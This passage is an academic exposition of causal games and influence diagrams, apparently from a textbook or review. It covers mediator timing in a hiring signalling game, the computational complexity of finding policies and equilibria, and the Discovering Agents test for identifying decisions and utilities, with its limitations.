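A coin toss before the journey wouldn't help, because it would only pick one of the two fixed plans. Lee and Bareinboim's observation that a single agent never needs to randomise therefore depends on the agent being able to use a different rule at each decision. The same issue arises in reinforcement learning, where agents often apply one rule at every step and have no memory of earlier steps.

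A coin tossed in advance lets one player coordinate their decisions, and a mediator can coordinate the decisions of several players. Fox and colleagues show that the mediator's timing matters. In their example, Alice applies for a job by sending Bob one of two messages, neither of which reduces her payoff. She is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Bob gets 10 for hiring her if she is hard-working, 0 for hiring her if she is lazy and 6 for rejecting her. Alice gets 4 for being hired if she is hard-working and 6 if she is lazy.

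If the mediator gives Alice her complete plan at the start, she learns which message to send if she is hard-working and can send it even if she is lazy, so Bob never hires her. Suppose instead that the mediator waits until Alice is about to choose. If she is hard-working, the mediator tells her which message Bob will accept. If she is lazy, she has to guess, and is right half the time. When Bob receives the correct message, Alice is hard-working with probability 2/3, so hiring her is worth 6.67 to him on average. Alice's expected payoff rises from 0 to 3.5, and Bob's from 6 to 6.5.

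### How hard these games are

Fox and colleagues also studied how long it takes to solve such games. Suppose the other players' rules are fixed, and one player wants to know whether any policy would earn more than a given amount. This is hard because the player may have a huge number of policies, and calculating the payoff of even one can be difficult in a large network. In general, the problem is complete for NP^PP, a class of search problems in which checking a proposed solution may require a hard probability calculation. If the graph's treewidth is bounded, the payoffs are easy to calculate, but the player must still search through the policies, and the problem is NP-complete. If the player has only a few decisions with a few observations each, the search is easy, but calculating the payoffs can still be hard.

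Checking whether a given policy profile is a Nash equilibrium is just as hard, even when the relevance graph has no cycles. Without sufficient recall, a game may have no equilibrium unless players use mixed policies. Deciding whether it has an equilibrium without mixed policies is NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve that problem, even if P equals NP.

Sufficient recall guarantees an equilibrium, and checking the graph for it takes polynomial time. If the relevance graph for all the players has no cycles, there is an equilibrium in which no player randomises. One can find it in polynomial time if each decision has only a few observations and best responses are easy to calculate.

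### Finding the decisions

All these methods require somebody to label the decisions and utilities first. This is easy when the decision-maker is a doctor or a firm, but harder when it is an AI system made of several parts that engineers trained separately. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for identifying agents, which it defines as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is one, since it would change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it.

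The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the other side one time in four. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse gets a payoff (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese. Going right therefore succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, a mouse that has learned of the change will go left.

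To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter must make the same change in every run and wait for the mouse to adapt. This corresponds to an announced intervention in a causal game. Moving the cheese in just one run, after the mouse has learned its rule, is an ordinary intervention on a variable and doesn't change the rule. This corresponds to an unannounced intervention.

The test has three steps:

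1. Hold all the variables and mechanisms fixed except two. Vary one of the two, and draw an arrow from it to the other if the other responds.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, check two things: that V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else, and that it stops responding when V no longer affects anything else. If both hold, mark the arrow as terminal.
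3. For each terminal arrow from W's mechanism to V's, label W a utility and V a decision. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

At first, the mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the location of the cheese. If its position (X) no longer affects whether it gets the cheese (U), it stops responding to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means to something else. It still responds to the location of the cheese when the test removes U's effects, because U has none. If its choice (D) no longer affects where it goes, it stops responding to anything. The test therefore labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance variable.

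Kenton and colleagues prove that the test recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from other agents' groups, where a decision is linked to a utility if it can affect it.
- After every intervention, the agents play a subgame-perfect equilibrium.
- Agents break ties in a consistent way, so they don't switch rules without a reason.
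- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

They also prove that, under these assumptions, a mechanism has an arrow to a decision's mechanism exactly when it is s-reachable from that decision. S-reachability normally guarantees a dependence only in some model on the graph, but the last assumption lets the experimenter try all the deterministic models, including artificial ones like those in the completeness proofs. In practice, an experimenter could try only a few changes and might miss a dependence.

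The result also depends on what counts as the system. An ordinary thermostat would not adapt if a heater started cooling the room. If its designers had known the heater would do this, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent by this definition. Likewise, a program that has finished training is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Applying the test to such a program would therefore require retraining it after each change.

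### Where the labels go wrong

The first assumption excludes some important cases. If a human and a robot share a utility, the test assigns all their decisions to one agent. The test also fails if no directed path leads from a player's decision to their own payoff. Suppose the first player's choice affects only the second player's payoff. The second player doesn't see that choice, and their own choice affects both payoffs. The first player can then influence their own payoff only through the rule that the second player adopts in response. The method assumes that players don't plan this way, so it labels the first player's decision and utility as chance variables.

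The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a utility, the test labels its parents as utilities, and if they leave out a decision, it labels that decision's children as decisions.

Mislabeling a diagram can lead to wrong conclusions about incentives. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, one program, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic's goal is to predict accurately. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a diagram with the critic as the only agent shows no incentive to influence the world or the reward, although the system as a whole clearly tries to do both. The test finds two agents, so the single-agent theorems about incentives don't apply. Treating the actor and critic as a single agent reveals the expected incentives.

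Even a correctly labelled ordinary diagram can omit an important dependence between mechanisms. Everitt and colleagues' redesigned recommender gets utility from predicted clicks instead of real ones, so the diagram shows no incentive to control the user's opinions. But suppose the model that predicts clicks learned from past users. If people's opinions had responded differently to posts, the model would have learned different predictions, and the recommender would have learned a different policy. The mechanised graph shows this as a path from the mechanism for changed opinions, through the mechanism for the utility, to the recommender's policy node. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests for incentives are reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

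*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises their method for depending on whether the modeller draws the mechanisms. In the mouse example, the test finds an agent only if the graph includes the mechanisms, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. The method also assumes that some variables represent utilities, and it classifies a system as either an agent or not. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure based on how accurately one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal.
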